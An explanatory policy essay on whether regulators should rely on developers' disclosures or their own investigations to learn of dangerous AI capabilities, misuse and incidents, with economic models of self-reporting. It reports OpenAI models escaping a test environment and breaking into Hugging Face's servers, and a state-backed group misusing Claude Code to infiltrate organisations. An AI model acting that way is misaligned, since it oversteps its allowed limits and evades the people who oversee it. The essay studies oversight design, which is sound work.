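# Disclosure versus investigative enforcement for dual-use AI technology

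## Two ways for a regulator to learn of a danger

The company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) system can tell the regulator that the system is dangerous or that someone is misusing it, or the regulator can investigate for itself. A disclosure regime relies mainly on companies' reports, while an investigative regime relies mainly on the regulator's own requests, subpoenas, inspections and tests. The choice affects how early officials learn of a danger and how far they can trust the information they receive.

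Suppose a developer's tests show, weeks before release, that a new model can break into widely used software. Nobody outside the company knows. No one has lost data or money, so there is no complaint to follow up, and the model does not yet have a public name. How could a regulator find out?

Something close to this happened in early 2026 at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 24 February the company gave its staff access to an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff had begun to use it. Its existence had already become public by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new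 AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search.

Anthropic never kept the model completely secret. It gave some customers early access and supplied the model to outside testers, including government organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, also mentions continuing discussions with US officials about the model's hacking abilities. But Anthropic chose all of these channels. Otherwise, an official could have heard of the model through the leak, or perhaps from an employee willing to speak without permission, and it is hard to name another route.

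### Capabilities, misuse and incidents

Mythos Preview is dual-use technology, meaning technology that has ordinary beneficial uses and can also do serious harm, by design or through misuse. Export law uses the term more narrowly. The summary of the European Union's export rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. A tool for finding software flaws fits either meaning. The wider one suits AI better because the harmful user may be a fraudster or a student rather than an army.

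The good and bad uses of such a model are hard to separate. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that, in their tests at Anthropic, the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model for these skills, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore cannot report such a danger from its plans and has to test the trained model. A regulator who reads only the plans will miss what the tests would show.

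The tests revealed a hazardous capability, which is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if someone used or released it, whether or not any has occurred. Misuse is harmful use of a model by a customer or an outsider. Nolan describes a case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The campaign was already running when Anthropic detected it. The company spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

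An incident is an event in which a model or its developer caused harm or lost control of the system. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that this happened during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. The categories can overlap, since here a test of a hazardous capability became an incident.

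Even so, it is useful to distinguish them, because different people see them first. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attack and mentions a report to law enforcement, but the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI, whose security team had also noticed unusual activity, named its own models five days later. So a victim can report an attack to the authorities without being able to tell them whose system did the damage. Victims of misuse have much the same problem, since they may see an intruder but have no obvious way to tell which AI tool the intruder used. The developer's own records can often supply that information.

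A test result has no victim at all. The people who ran the test know about it, along with whomever they choose to tell.

### What the developer knows and the state does not

Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one side knows things the other side needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, a developer knows its training data, its own test results and any safety problems it ran into while building the model. Much of this never leaves the company, in some cases for legitimate reasons. Firms that keep quiet about training data, for instance, may be protecting intellectual property or the security of the model.

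A regulator can learn more about a model once it is on the market, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with models that a company keeps for its own use, which get no such outside scrutiny. Those models may also be riskier to run, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs on company machines.

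AI rules mostly impose duties at release, while other industries face them earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before a patient can buy the product. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that without better visibility, a company could in the extreme case train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

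According to the same paper, standard tests often miss important capabilities, and nobody has a dependable way to turn a test score into a level of risk. An official with the developer's complete file would still have to decide what it meant, and the developer may be only slightly better able to judge.

### The forms of disclosure

A firm can disclose by choice or because the law requires it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the federal government would spend up to a month vetting advanced models for national security risks before their public release, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). California and New York, by contrast, have passed laws that require some reports.

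Disclosure also needs an audience, which may be the public, the regulator or other firms. Anthropic used all three for Mythos Preview. It published the system card, talked to officials, and gave the model to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable. It was more careful with the flaws the model had found, which it reported privately to the people who maintain the software. Carlini and colleagues explain that more than 99% of these flaws were still unpatched in April, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. For some flaws, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but will let anyone check later that Anthropic had the document it described. A regulator designing a disclosure rule for hazardous capabilities also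 has to choose who should be told what, since a public warning reaches attackers as well as defenders.

A firm may have to report before release, on a fixed schedule or after an event, and each timing leaves something out. Reports due before release never cover a model that stays inside the company. Scheduled reports go out of date quickly. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily through February, so by March the system may be able to do things that the assessment did not cover. Reports after an event describe the failure but reveal little about the ordinary operations that led up to it.

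In the United States, duties to make a danger public mostly apply after an event. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a firm which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Such an obligation usually requires a data breach, a loss to investors, harm to consumers or a rule specific to one industry. None of these would apply to the developer in the opening example.

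*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. It treats where, to whom and how often to disclose as separate decisions. The paper also acknowledges the risk that companies may treat any such list as the most they need to say.

### The ladder of investigation

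Investigation is better thought of as a ladder. The higher an authority climbs, the less it depends on the firm's own account.

1. Information request. The authority asks the firm for answers or documents. The firm writes the answers, and has a good deal of room in deciding what to put in them.
2. Subpoena. The authority issues a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, with penalties for refusal. It can now read what employees wrote to each other, as well as what the firm prepared for official eyes.
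3. Inspection. Officials visit the premises, examine records and systems, and question staff. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, a comparison that Kwon and Casper draw.
4. The authority's own test. Officials run the model themselves and measure what it can do.

The British government tested Mythos Preview itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Because the institute runs different companies' models through the same exercise, it can make comparisons that no single developer's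 report would support. The institute acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result could not establish whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

This was an official test, but it was hardly an adversarial investigation, because Anthropic had supplied the model to its outside testers. The Associated Press reported that the American tests in which Mythos Preview found weaknesses in classified government systems also took place while the company was cooperating with US agencies. An authority that tests by invitation learns a lot about the models it receives, but nothing about those that companies don't submit.

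Compulsory powers do not fully solve this. Kwon and Casper examine a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would entitle the Department of Energy to obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But to make a request, officials must already know that the law covers the company and that the model exists. On Kwon and Casper's reading, a company could run a powerful internal system for years until a whistleblower or a release revealed it.

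### Which regime carries the weight

A regulator can learn of a danger without having the power to stop it. Licensing gives the state that power in advance by requiring a firm to get permission before release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recommends extending licensing to very large training runs. Liability makes a firm pay after harm has occurred. A California bill would have imposed it for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed the bill. Licensing and liability both depend on the information that disclosure and investigation supply, but a state can have disclosure and investigation without either. Just Security stresses that when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, no regulator had the authority to require it to do so.

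Most real systems combine disclosure and investigation because officials need reports to know where to look and investigations to check whether the reports are true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls its version of this "trust but verify". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how European Union authorities receive reports from companies and also have extensive powers to look for risks and violations themselves. The California and New York laws rely more heavily on disclosure. Kwon and Casper found that they require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries.

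A rough test of whether a regulator relies mainly on disclosure or on investigation is to imagine that firms stopped reporting and ask what it would still learn. At a nuclear plant with resident inspectors, it would still learn a great deal. After an AI incident or a case of misuse, victims such as Hugging Face would still come forward, and an investigator could work backwards from the damage, though tracing the model responsible might take much longer. The regulator would learn almost nothing about a hazardous capability in an unreleased model unless it already had inspectors or testers inside the company. Occasional visits would be a poor substitute, because officials would have no outside sign of when to make one.

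## The case for disclosure and the case for investigation

A regulator that depends on the developer for almost all its information about an unreleased model can try to make the developer's disclosures reliable, or it can investigate the model itself. The argument for each approach has three premises.

The case for disclosure assumes that the developer learns of a danger first and understands it best, that the law or its own interest can get it to tell the truth, and that its report will arrive in time for someone to prevent the harm. The case for investigation assumes that firms have the most reason to hide the most important information, that an agency can find what they hide, and that finding it prevents more harm than the search causes. The two cases are partly compatible, since a person can believe both that developers know the most about their models and that they will hide the worst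 of what they know.

### The developer as the source

Developers hold "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which academics wrote at the governor's request. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think that for the foreseeable future the public will have to rely on what large developers find out, even under strict regulation and with many more independent testers. They admit that this "may be disturbing, for obvious reasons".

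But a firm can't disclose a danger it hasn't looked for. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes an American drug company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. After doctors began to report deaths, the American Medical Association's laboratory ran the first toxicity test and found a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and the company had no toxicity finding to disclose before that test.

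The California group also doubts developers, calling them "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology" when they work alone. It wants outsiders to test models too, and says that thousands would be willing, but companies' terms of service often forbid the work. A fair test of the premise that developers know about dangers first and best would involve giving independent testers a model at the same time as the developer's own staff and comparing what each group found. If the outsiders regularly caught serious dangers that the staff had missed, the developer would not be the best informed, though it might still be the first to know. When an incident occurs, the developer may not even be first, since a victim such as Hugging Face may notice before the developer understands what its model has done.

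Developers may have less to lose from honest disclosure than one would expect. The California group points out that firms already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, and that an independently verified record of sound safety practice can protect a developer in court. Making every firm's record public would also make careless firms stand out, which the group hopes will lead to a "race to the top".

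The tobacco companies are the obvious counterexample. The same group recounts that in 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The full story came out through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998. But no law had required the companies to publish their research, so this is better evidence against relying on self-interest than against legal duties. The evidence against legal duties is perhaps more worrying. The California group cites low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines, and many of the people who failed to report presumably had little to hide.

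A regulator can try to check the information it receives, but doing so uses up much of the money that disclosure seemed to save. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether the US government could carry out four kinds of AI rule: public disclosure, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. Disclosure appeared cheapest to set up, because the firm collects the information and the agency only has to specify what it wants. However, catching false statements and omissions takes auditors or whistleblowers.

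A researcher could estimate how truthful firms are by collecting cases in which a danger came to light some other way, such as through a leak, a lawsuit or an outside test, and counting how many the firm had already reported. The sample would lean towards badly kept secrets. It would also show only how firms behave under the penalties in force at the time, and economists who study self-reporting find that whether firms report depends heavily on how likely the authority is to catch them anyway.

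The remaining premise is that a warning comes in time. Hazardous capabilities suit disclosure well in this respect because a developer can test a model before releasing it and warn people before anyone is hurt. Anthropic gave software companies early access to Mythos Preview for this reason. Even so, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. Whether a warning comes in time depends on how long repairs take as well as when the warning is given.

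Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that large developers report at regular intervals on whether they have discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or using. Between those reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. Requiring a report for each "new model" would invite arguments about what counts as new, because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because the duty would fall on the company as a whole, it could cover dangers that are not properties of a model, such as poor protection for a secret training method or a saboteur on the staff.

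Disclosure also gives agencies more reports to read. The California group cites an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although it thinks the benefits are probably far greater. It advises regulators to begin with a narrow list of reportable harms, since broad lists have brought agencies too many trivial reports. However, a narrow list may leave out dangers nobody expected. For each reported danger, it would be useful to know when the firm first saw it, when the agency read the report, when somebody could have acted and when harm could have begun.

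### The agency as the source

A developer that admits to a serious danger may have to delay a product, answer lawsuits or face new rules, and these consequences are likely to grow with the danger. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories accused developers of being less than open about cases of losing control of unreleased models. The letter gives no details, but there is a documented parallel in the oil industry. According to the California report, the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet in 1980 that played down the risks of climate change, six months after an engineer had warned the institute's own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

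Anthropic published a serious finding about Mythos Preview, which does not fit well with the view that developers have more reason to hide more serious dangers. A dangerous capability is also a sign of a powerful product, so a developer has a commercial reason to talk about it. It has less reason to publicise a model that breaks out of its test environment. Misuse may fall between the two, because a firm that catches a criminal among its customers can present this as good policing. The incentive to hide a danger therefore probably depends on its kind as well as its seriousness. To settle the matter, a researcher could sort known dangers by seriousness and check whether firms reported the worst ones less often.

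An agency also has to be able to find what a firm hides, but it would have few places to search. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and *Certified Safe* argues that the most capable models are also few because so few companies can afford to train them. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that government staff can run demanding tests.

It is harder to say how many governments could do the same. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. They also report that a 2020 presidential order required US agencies to publish inventories of the AI they were using, but at best half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. An earlier inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year. Supporters of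 investigation can point out that the agencies' disclosures were incomplete and that outside researchers noticed. Supporters of disclosure can reply that a thorough search took a large team a long time, even though nobody was trying very hard to deceive them. A more direct test would be to give examiners a model with a dangerous ability that its makers had deliberately concealed, and see how often the examiners found it.

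*Certified Safe* uses aviation to argue that the search would do more good than harm. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve each type of aircraft, and American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Those figures cover only American carriers, so they leave out the two Boeing 737 Max crashes abroad, and they end before the collision over Washington in January 2025. They also don't show how much of this safety is due to official approval. *Certified Safe* lists serious obstacles to copying the system. Officials would have to specify what makes a model ready for use, and researchers would have to invent reliable experiments to demonstrate it.

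Investigators can also examine the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have reason to keep their models just under the threshold, and officials would respond by auditing how they counted computing power. This would burden both sides heavily "without any commensurate gain in actual safety or security". Guha and colleagues describe auditing as effective but expensive, and they warn that any rule that slows updates can also slow fixes. The money and time an investigation takes are visible in budgets and delayed releases, but the harm it prevents never happens and so goes uncounted. The best way to measure that benefit is probably to compare similar firms with and without inspections, as researchers have done in other industries.

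### Disclosure and little else

Many supporters of free markets reject investigative enforcement altogether, and some also oppose compulsory disclosure, mainly because they think officials are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says that thirty years ago no lawmaker or regulator expected the internet to produce thriving online retail, and argues that tougher regulation would have been disastrous. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, would first ask whether existing rules already cover a concern. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, opposes creating a federal body to make AI rules and would leave oversight to the agencies that already supervise each industry. Thierer, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, wants to pause AI regulation while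 people learn more.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, also an opinion article, comes closer to a disclosure-only rule. Under its proposal, developers would maintain security frameworks that explain how they assess capabilities, monitor risks and update their safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and measurements, because Congress "will not write technical requirements fast enough". The slowness of legislation is a good reason to prefer disclosure, since a duty to explain one's methods does not go out of date when the methods change, and legislators can impose it without first agreeing on what a safe model is. Guha and colleagues make the same point about police use of facial recognition. A ban needs broad agreement that the technology does more harm than good, but people who disagree about that can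 still support a disclosure rule if they agree that the public should know about it.

Even light rules can be a burden if every state writes its own. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for Cato, Londono (2026) would accept a federal framework only if it replaced state laws, since a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The White House proposed a national framework in March 2026 that would override many state AI laws. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) found that the proposal lacked detail but welcomed an approach "focused on harms rather than speculative risks". *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the plan would override state laws on the most serious risks while making "no mention of any transparency requirements" of its own.

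The main disagreement is over whether the risks are "speculative." A policy that waits for harm offers little protection against a hazardous capability, but some alarms are false. Guha and colleagues recall the panic of 2010 over amateur biologists building viruses at home, which faded without the predicted disasters. They also checked a widely reported claim that chatbots could help students start a pandemic, and found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, though that comparison involved the chatbots of 2023. The British institute's measurements of Mythos Preview are harder to call speculative, even though they came from a simulation. If the dangers that developers report before any harm occurs usually prove real, the case for waiting is much weaker.

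### Trust but verify

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, is the best-known attempt to combine the two arguments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and in the study's words it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

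Under this approach, developers report because they know the most, and officials check the reports because developers may not always tell the truth. It therefore needs a competent agency, as investigation does. A report makes the agency's job easier by giving officials specific claims to test, but it does not show them what the firm left out. How much checking California can do is disputed. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the summaries of internal risks that the law requires. Singer and colleagues themselves say the state must strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some people involved in the California studies now work for developers, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write both and has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the second and has joined OpenAI.

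The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants something stronger. It argues that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and asks Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set them and to make independent audits compulsory. Under SB 53, by contrast, companies write their own safety frameworks. The two camps therefore disagree about who should decide what is safe, as well as how the government should find out. The coalition mainly criticizes voluntary promises, so its letter leaves open how well a legal duty to disclose would work if backed by real penalties. Some senators want to try such a duty. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies.

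Ball and Ramakrishnan decline to choose a point on this scale. They think "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind" are justified, and they describe constant inspection, like that of nuclear plants, as the most a law could demand. Their proposal to regulate the company instead of the model would be compatible with either approach.

### A truthful report that nobody can act on

Suppose disclosure works as intended. A month before release, a developer finds that its new model can take over the control systems of a common type of water plant, and it sends an accurate report to the office named in the law. The official who reads it has no power to delay the release and no colleague who can judge whether the test was sound.

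Guha and colleagues note that disclosure works best when the recipient can understand the information, act on it and verify it. A fuel-economy figure helps a buyer who is choosing between two minivans. The official with the water-plant report has no such choice and could not verify the report's figure.

An office that understood the developer's report but had no power to block the model could still warn the plants' operators, press the developer to wait, or explain the danger to a stronger agency. If it had the power but lacked the skill to judge the report, it might block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, depending on how alarming the report sounded. Investigation would not fix the lack of power, since an inspector who found the same result would also be unable to block the model. It might fix the lack of skill, because an agency that runs its own tests has to employ people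 who could also understand a developer's tests.

A defender of disclosure can reply that others besides the government could use the report. The water companies could disconnect their controls from the internet if somebody warned them in time. The developer might hesitate to release a model after putting the danger in writing. Legislators would have a concrete reason to create the missing power, although doing so would take much longer than a month. Singer and colleagues expect California's reports to be useful in roughly this way. But the report could also make matters worse, because the company could truthfully say that it had informed the government, and the public might assume that somebody there had looked into the danger.

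The problem is smaller for misuse and incidents than for hazardous capabilities, which may involve no crime. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, so police and prosecutors already have powers to act on a truthful report of an attack.

In September 2026, senators were discussing new federal powers over AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government stop unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might gain the right to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. These powers would not in themselves give the government the technical expertise to assess that proof. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal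 testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing the following month.

Such an agency would also need time. The official with the water-plant report would have about 30 days. By comparison, *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug after the poisonings of 1937. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects.

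## When a firm will report itself

The developer in the water-plant example sent its report without hesitating. A real company would first compare the costs of reporting and staying silent. Economists first modelled this choice mainly for taxpayers and later applied the models to polluters. In these models, a firm that cares only about money will report itself if it thinks the authority is likely enough to find out anyway.

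### The reporting condition

The models build on Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumed that people break the law when doing so is worth more to them than any other use of their time. Deterrence then depends on the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. To someone who is indifferent to risk, a one-in-five chance of a $50 million fine is as bad as a certain fine of $10 million. Catching people takes police and courts, but raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, so a government can save money by halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine. Becker recognized that this has a limit, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments become very harsh.

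Becker's offenders simply wait to see whether anyone catches them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave them another option, which is to confess and pay a smaller, fixed penalty. Let p be the detection probability, F the penalty for an offence that the firm did not report, and r the penalty for one that it did. Silence costs the firm pF on average, and a report costs it r for certain. The firm will therefore report only if

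r ≤ pF

In a hypothetical case where p is 0.2 and F is $50 million, pF is $10 million. The firm will report only if the penalty for reporting is $10 million or less.

A firm that confesses and pays $10 million saves nothing on average, because it had only a one-in-five chance of having to pay the $50 million fine. Breaking the rule has an expected cost of $10 million under either system, so deterrence is the same, and only firms that stand to gain more than that would commit the offence. Deterrence would weaken only if the authority set the reporting penalty lower. At $4 million, for instance, offences worth between $4 million and $10 million would become profitable.

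Self-reporting makes enforcement cheaper because the agency doesn't need to examine firms that have confessed. Suppose 40 of 100 firms break a rule and each examination costs the agency $1 million. Without self-reporting, the agency examines 20 firms at random, which costs $20 million. With self-reporting, the 40 firms confess and the agency examines a fifth of the remaining 60, which costs $12 million. It collects an average of $400 million in fines either way. Firms that dislike risk also benefit because they pay a known amount.

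Self-reporting does not always save money. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the agency has to process every confession, whereas without self-reporting it deals only with the offenders it catches. In the example, the saving would disappear if handling a confession cost more than $250,000. Malik studied the problem independently in 1993, allowing for costly punishments and inaccurate monitoring. According to the survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), Malik found that under self-reporting an agency should audit firms less often but would punish them more often, so the overall benefit depends on whether auditing or punishment is more expensive.

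### Why the inspections have to continue

If the system works perfectly, the 12 remaining examinations find nothing, because every guilty firm has already confessed. But firms confess because of those examinations. If the agency stopped them to save $12 million a year, which could seem reasonable when they never catch anyone, p would fall to zero and the confessions would stop.

The highest workable reporting penalty would fall in proportion to the probability of detection. With F still at $50 million, a probability of 0.02 brings the limit down to $1 million. If detection is impossible, a firm has no financial reason to report even if reporting carries no penalty, since it would still have to pay lawyers and answer officials' questions. A disclosure regime that depends on firms' self-interest therefore also needs an investigative regime, although investigators may never contact most firms.

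Becker's trade-off could avoid this problem only if the law allows enormous fines, the firm can pay them and a court would impose them. A detection probability of one in a thousand and a fine of $10 billion also give an expected penalty of $10 million, so a government could in principle employ hardly any inspectors.

### The gain from early repair

Self-reporting can also lead to earlier cleanup. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) considered violations where cleaning up afterwards does some good. Firms that report themselves always clean up when it is worth doing, but silent firms pay for cleanup only if the authority catches them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals are using a model to steal $2 million a week and that the developer could stop them by closing some accounts. If the developer reports and acts after one week, the victims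 lose $2 million. If it does nothing and the authority discovers the scheme after ten weeks, they lose $20 million, and the authority may never discover it.

In practice, a developer may well close the accounts without telling anyone, because it has its own reasons to get rid of criminals. The gain Innes describes is probably larger when someone else has to make the repair. A developer whose model finds flaws in other companies' software can't patch that software, and the people who can won't start until they hear about the flaws.

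Innes found a second advantage. When every firm reports, nobody pays the penalty for silence, so the government can raise it at no cost and inspect less often. Doubling F to $100 million would let the agency halve p to 0.1 and still obtain confessions at $10 million.

However, the penalty for the original event should not rise along with the penalty for hiding it. In Heyes's example, if the coastguard punishes oil spills too heavily, tanker captains will keep quiet in the hope that nobody traces the oil to their ships, and the clean-up will start late. Livernois and McKenna (1996) extended this reasoning with a model in which a firm that reports a broken pollution control must also repair it. They found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for the violation lead more firms to comply, and that the cheapest policy is to set that fine at zero. The firm must still make the repair, and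 it can still be punished for concealing the problem.

### What a cap on penalties does

If F falls to $1 million, about the maximum under California's SB 53, and p is 0.2, the expected penalty for silence is $200,000. If the law sets no penalty for reporting, but a report would delay a model's release and cost the developer $30 million, reporting is 150 times as expensive as silence. More inspectors would not solve the problem, because even a firm certain to be fined would rather lose $1 million than $30 million.

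This comparison leaves out the possibility that an authority that finds the danger itself can impose the same delay. If it can, silence costs the firm p times $31 million, or $6.2 million on average, of which only $200,000 comes from the fine. The threat of delay is therefore thirty times as strong an incentive to report as the fine, but it is still not enough. The detection probability p would have to reach about 97% for reporting to cost less than silence. If p stayed at 0.2, the fine would have to be $120 million.

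How much a firm loses by reporting also depends on the recipient's powers. The official in the water-plant example could not delay the release, so the developer lost little by telling the truth, and a possible fine of $1 million might have been enough to persuade it. Firms have more reason to withhold information from an authority that can act on it. If a legislature gives a regulator the power to block models but leaves the penalty for silence at $1 million, the regulator may receive fewer honest reports than before.

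The regulator could encourage reporting by promising not to delay any model whose developer reports a danger. But the public may need that delay, for example while water companies disconnect their controls. The regulator could also pay for reports. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes research by Peng Sun of Duke University and colleagues, who found that rewards that decline between inspections could be cheaper and more effective than inspecting more often. In the example with the capped fine, a developer that expected no delay if it kept quiet would want at least $29.8 million to report. Few legislators would want to pay an AI company that much for admitting that its product was dangerous, and the payment might encourage developers to create more dangers to report.

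A more practical option is to make future treatment depend on past honesty. Heyes describes a model by the economist Winston Harrington in which an agency sorts firms into a good group and a bad group according to their last inspection. It overlooks violations by firms in the good group but imposes the maximum penalty on violators in the bad group. Firms in the bad group comply partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the good group, so a small fine has a larger effect than its size suggests. An AI regulator could similarly place a developer that hid a danger under close inspection for several years. This might cost the developer much more than $1 million, but it is unclear whether it would outweigh a $30 million delay.

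### Misuse, incidents and test results

The detection probability is the chance that the authority discovers what the firm failed to report, not just that somebody notices the harm. In a misuse case, the authority has to learn of the attack, trace it to a particular model and establish that the developer knew. If, for illustration, these steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the detection probability is only 0.1, even though the authority learns of half of all attacks.

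An incident with an outside victim should be easier to discover, because the victim has reason to complain and the developer's own system caused the damage. An internal test result will usually come out only through a leak. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much these differences matter. Its last two columns give the most that reporting could cost the firm, including fines and delays, before staying silent became cheaper.

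| What the firm could report | Invented detection probability | Limit if F is $50 million | Limit if F is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident with an outside victim | 0.5 | $25 million | $500,000 |
| Misuse by a customer | 0.1 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Internal test result | 0.01 | $500,000 | $10,000 |

A single penalty for all three would produce many reports of incidents and hardly any of test results. To make a firm as willing to report a test result as an incident, the penalty for hiding the test result would have to be fifty times the penalty for hiding the incident, or the authority would have to find a way to see inside the company. An incident that stays within the company, such as a model escaping from its test environment without reaching anyone else's computers, should be grouped with test results.

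The savings from self-reporting also depend on the type of enforcement. When the authority knows that something has happened but not who did it, one confession ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of enforcement investigation and note that self-reporting then removes its cost entirely. This would apply to most incidents with outside victims, and to some misuse. With hidden test results, the authority has to examine each firm to learn whether it is hiding anything, and one developer's confession provides no information about the others. Kaplow and Shavell also describe monitoring, in which an officer watches everyone who passes, as police do at the roadside. The officer is still needed after one driver admits to speeding. Inspectors who worked permanently inside AI companies would be in much the same position, so self-reporting would save little on their salaries, even if the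 reports were useful for other reasons.

The reduction a firm needs in return for confessing, F minus pF, shrinks as the probability of detection rises. With a $50 million penalty, it is $40 million when the probability is 0.2 but only $10 million once investigators have gathered enough evidence to raise the probability to 0.8. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that an early confession deserves a large reduction and a late one a small reduction. A developer whose model has attacked another company may see the probability rise within days as the victim examines its records. A developer with a test result to report has no reason to hurry, because the probability may never rise.

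### A penalty for silence

In most of these models, the firm has done something wrong and the reporting penalty charges it for the harm. A hazardous capability, however, is usually not an offence. No law forbids a developer to discover that its model can find flaws in software, and the public is better off if the developer knows. Penalizing the discovery would discourage testing. For hazardous capabilities, r should therefore be zero, and F should be a penalty for failing to report.

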